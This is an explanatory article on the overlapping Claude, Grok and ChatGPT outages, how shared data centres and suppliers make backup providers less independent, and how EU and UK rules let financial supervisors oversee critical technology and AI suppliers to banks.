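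Anthropic is one of those companies, even though Claude competes with Grok. SpaceXAI has two large data centres in Memphis. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the first, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the code editor Cursor share the second, which is about four times as powerful, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX stock market filing that puts Anthropic's payments at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

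The Memphis fault probably caused at least part of Claude's outage. Claude and Grok failed about four minutes apart, and Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue". According to the AI-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), users received "overloaded" errors, as they would if Claude had lost some of its chips and the rest couldn't handle the demand. A partial loss of chips would also explain why some Claude models kept working. Claude recovered about 50 minutes before Grok, but this is weak evidence either way because Anthropic has other suppliers and may have moved work to them.

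But Anthropic did not say that its problem started in Memphis, and SpaceXAI did not say which of its two data centres had failed. If the first one failed, Anthropic would have lost chips that Grok wasn't using, so Grok's outage would need a further explanation, such as a network or power connection that both sites shared.

### Why ChatGPT failed too

Some users suspected that people had rushed to ChatGPT because Claude and Grok were down, and had overloaded it. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* describes this as a possible "domino effect".

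A cascade of this kind can happen. For example, one provider might handle 60 units of work while a second handles 40 and has enough chips for 48. If the first fails and a third of its work moves to the second, the second needs capacity for 60 units. It either turns away a fifth of the requests or slows down for everyone, including its original customers. Two providers with no common supplier can therefore fail together because each is the other's backup.

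OpenAI's explanation doesn't fit this theory well. It said a routing error had made ChatGPT and Codex unavailable to some users. Some of them saw a "404" message, which normally means a server can't find a page, not that it is too busy. OpenAI also fixed the error while Claude and Grok were still down, when any extra traffic would still have been arriving. Extra traffic could have exposed a fault in the routing or caused the second period of errors, but OpenAI has not indicated that it did.

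Other users suspected the internet company Cloudflare because its identifiers appeared on ChatGPT's error pages. Cloudflare adds an identifier to every response it passes on, so these show only that the traffic went through its network.

Coincidence is a more plausible explanation than it may seem. If ChatGPT had five faults a month at random times, there would be about a 2 percent chance of one starting during a given outage of two and three quarter hours. If a rival had 50 outages of that length in a year, a ChatGPT fault would start during about one of them.

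The most likely explanation is that Claude and Grok shared a cause and ChatGPT failed separately, but no company has confirmed this. eWeek noted that none of the companies had linked the incidents, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* left open whether the services shared a hidden dependency.

### Two outages that suppliers caused

In two other cases, OpenAI traced an outage to a supplier. On 18 November 2025, many people couldn't open ChatGPT's website for about three hours. OpenAI (2025) blamed a faulty configuration at a networking provider, which it didn't name. The outage coincided with a failure at Cloudflare.

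Cloudflare traced the failure to a file that helped its software tell bots from people. A change to a database's permissions filled the file with duplicate entries and doubled its size. The software had a fixed limit on how many entries it could load, and it crashed when the file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare sent the file to its machines around the world every few minutes, so the fault spread quickly.

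Claude's website also went down that morning, along with X and many sites unrelated to AI, so switching to it from ChatGPT's website didn't help. People could still use ChatGPT's phone app, because the app and OpenAI's API didn't depend on the part that had failed.

The second case, on 23 July 2026, lasted nearly seven hours. OpenAI reported that faulty network maintenance at an infrastructure provider had disrupted traffic in one region. Service recovered after about three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic protection against floods of hostile traffic then caused a second wave of errors. This time the API was affected, so companies that had built products on OpenAI's models had trouble too.

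A second route to the same model was enough of a backup in November, but in July a customer needed a model in another region or from another provider.

### How much a second provider helps

An AI service that is down 0.5 percent of the time is unavailable for about 44 hours a year. If two such services fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, or about 13 minutes. A second provider would then be excellent protection for most businesses.

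In the beta-factor model with β = 0.2, a fifth of each service's downtime comes from a cause that stops both, such as a fault in a shared data centre. That cause stops both for 0.1 percent of the year, or 8.8 hours. The remaining failures overlap for another eight minutes, so both services are down for nearly nine hours in total, about 40 times as long as before.

A customer would have to compare the dates of both services' past outages to notice the difference. But a few years of records may contain only one or two serious overlaps, and even a clear overlap can be hard to explain, as it was on 3 September.

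A backup that fails independently of the main service can be better than a much more reliable one that does not. If the independent backup were down 5 percent of the time, ten times as often as the other services, it and the main service would be down together for only 2.2 hours a year. A bank might therefore get more protection from a modest open-weight model on its own computers than from a second leading model in the same data centre as the first.

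Services can also lose their independence from each other over time. A company that chose Grok as its backup for Claude in April 2026 picked a service with its own data centres, but a month later Anthropic began renting space in them. The backup became less useful even though the company's contracts hadn't changed. Similarly, a company that used both Chrome and Firefox had two browser engines, but both relied on the same WebP library.

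### Why supervisors look beyond the individual bank

A bank can manage for a few hours without the chatbot on its website, but if it loses the system that checks payments for fraud, it has to delay payments or let them through unchecked. Its customers can often use another bank, but if 20 banks lose their fraud checks on the same morning, shops and employers may not be able to pay or get paid.

Supervisors have long required each bank to choose its suppliers carefully and plan for their failure. But a plan that looks sensible for one bank can fail when many banks act on their plans at once. For example, twenty banks might all plan to move from one cloud company to the same competitor, which would not have the capacity to take them all at the same time.

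The European Union and the United Kingdom have therefore given financial supervisors direct powers over some suppliers, even though those suppliers aren't financial companies.

### What the EU requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. A firm must keep a register of its contracts for technology services and give it to its supervisor. Before signing a contract for an important function, the firm must consider how hard the supplier would be to replace and whether it already depends heavily on that supplier or on closely connected ones. It also needs a tested exit plan.

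The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the financial system. They consider how much damage a failure would do, how important the supplier's customers are, whether those customers rely on it for essential work, and how easily they could switch to another supplier.

One of the three authorities then oversees each critical supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, for instance to how the supplier uses subcontractors. A supplier that refuses to give information or admit inspectors can face a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of $36.5 billion a year, that is up to $1 million a day. The recommendations aren't binding, but if a supplier ignores them, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks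 to stop using it.

Suppliers from outside the EU must also set up a subsidiary there within 12 months of being designated critical, or financial firms may no longer use them. The rule would apply to an American AI company if the authorities designated it.

### What the UK requires

The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if a failure of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then supervise those services. Their rules took effect in January 2025.

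A designated supplier must map the people, technology and subcontractors behind its services to financial firms. It must manage changes to its systems safely, test how it would cope with severe disruption and practise its response to incidents with some of its customers. After a serious incident, it must first tell the regulators and the affected firms the basic facts, and later the cause. The regulators can publicly censure a supplier or restrict its services to financial firms. Banks remain responsible for their choice of suppliers.

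If Anthropic had been a designated supplier and its outage on 3 September had disrupted banks seriously enough, these duties would have required it to tell the banks and the regulators what had failed. Banks that used Grok as a backup might then have learned whether Memphis was the cause. The public might not have found out, because the rules don't require suppliers to publish these reports.

### Whether AI companies have been designated

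The EU authorities published their first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025, the day of the Cloudflare failure. The 19 companies on it include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Cloudflare.

The three cloud companies also sell AI models. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock therefore buys it from a supplier under EU oversight, while a bank that buys the same model directly from Anthropic doesn't. That oversight covers Amazon's own service, such as its servers and how it handles incidents, but gives the authorities no direct power over how Anthropic trains Claude.

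The UK had been slower. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's January 2026 report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, criticised the government for not having designated any suppliers a year after the rules took effect. It urged the government to designate the AI and cloud companies that the financial system depends on.

There was a reasonable case for starting with cloud companies, because banks already ran essential systems on their servers, while many used language models mainly for tasks that staff could do without for a day. But a bank's reliance on a model can grow quickly. The bank may introduce it to summarise documents and later let it approve payments, without ever making one large decision to depend on it.

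A model that a bank downloads and runs itself fits neither regime well. If hundreds of banks used the same open-weight model, a defect in it could affect them all, but the developer might not be providing a service to any of them, so there might be no supplier to designate.

### What supervisors say about shared models

Most of these rules deal with suppliers that stop working. A shared model can also do harm while running normally, if it leads many banks to make the same mistake.

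The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. In *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025), it warned that a shared weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk and lend too much or too cheaply. It compared this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when many institutions mispriced risk together.

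Mistakes of the same size do more damage when all the banks make them in the same direction. If 20 banks each misjudge their future loan losses by £100 million, independently and with equal chances of guessing too high or too low, many of the errors cancel out and the total is typically wrong by about £450 million. If a shared model makes all 20 guess too low by £100 million, losses are £2 billion higher than expected, and every bank needs more money at the same time.

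The committee also worried about trading. If several firms' models react to bad news in the same way, the firms may all try to sell the same bonds. This common-mode failure can then start a cascade, because the falling price may force other firms to sell, even if they use a different model or none.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from the world's largest economies, listed similar risks in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They included dependence on a few suppliers and the risk of many firms acting alike in markets. The Board's follow-up report in October 2025 found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks, partly because they lacked data and defined AI in different ways from one another.

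Neither body showed that shared AI models had already caused a financial crisis. Their warnings rest on reasoning and on past crises that didn't involve AI. Evidence that models from different developers make similar mistakes gives the warnings some support, but most of it comes from multiple-choice tests, not from lending or trading.

### What one bank can't see

A bank can measure how often the AI model it uses is wrong. To judge how dangerous those errors are for the financial system, it would also need to know how many other banks use the model and for what. Those banks keep their contracts confidential, and AI providers rarely publish full customer lists.

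The bank may not know which models it uses. It might buy a fraud detector from one company and a tool for reading loan applications from another, without learning that both send their text to the same model. In the Bank of England and the FCA's 2024 survey of AI in financial services, 46 percent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. A third of all uses involved an outside supplier's system, and the three model suppliers that firms named most often made up 44 percent of all those named. These figures are now two years old.

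Better information might not change the bank's decision. If the most popular model is also the most accurate, choosing it reduces the bank's own losses, while much of the harm from a shared failure falls on other banks and their customers. The two employers in Kleinberg and Raghavan's paper had a similar reason to choose the same hiring algorithm.

Supervisors are in a better position because they can compare the registers of many firms. But the EU's registers list companies and services, not model versions, and a firm has to include a supplier's subcontractors only when they support an important function. Two banks might also use the same model for such different work that a defect would harm only one of them. To learn which banks a defect would harm, supervisors would have to ask each bank which version it uses, for which decisions, and what it would do without the model.

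### Why several vendors may not be enough

A bank that buys AI products from three vendors may still depend on one model. Suppose half of all vendors build on one developer's model, 30 percent on a second developer's and 20 percent on a third's, and the bank chooses its vendors without knowing which model each one uses. The chance that its three vendors use three different models is 6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 18 percent. In the other 82 percent of cases, at least two vendors share a model.

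Vendors with different models may still depend on the same data centre or network company, and different models can make the same mistakes. A bank therefore has to ask each vendor which model it uses, where the model runs and which companies carry its traffic. It also needs a contract that requires the vendor to announce changes, since the answers may be different six months later.

A public map of which data centres support which banks would help attackers as well as customers, so vendors have a legitimate reason not to publish everything. They could still give the details to supervisors, who could tell a bank that its main supplier and its backup share a data centre without saying where that data centre is.

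The bank can also test the backup by switching off its main model for an hour on a quiet day. The test would reveal a vendor that secretly relies on the same model only if the bank could block that model for every vendor at once. The test also wouldn't show whether the backup has enough capacity when thousands of other customers need it too. A bank with an essential service may therefore have to pay for reserved capacity.

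The safest fallback for the most important work may be one without a language model. If the AI system that checks payments fails, a bank could use a short list of fixed rules on its own computers, approve small payments to familiar accounts and have staff check the largest of the rest. This would catch less fraud and delay some honest customers, but the bank could keep it running through an outage at every AI provider.
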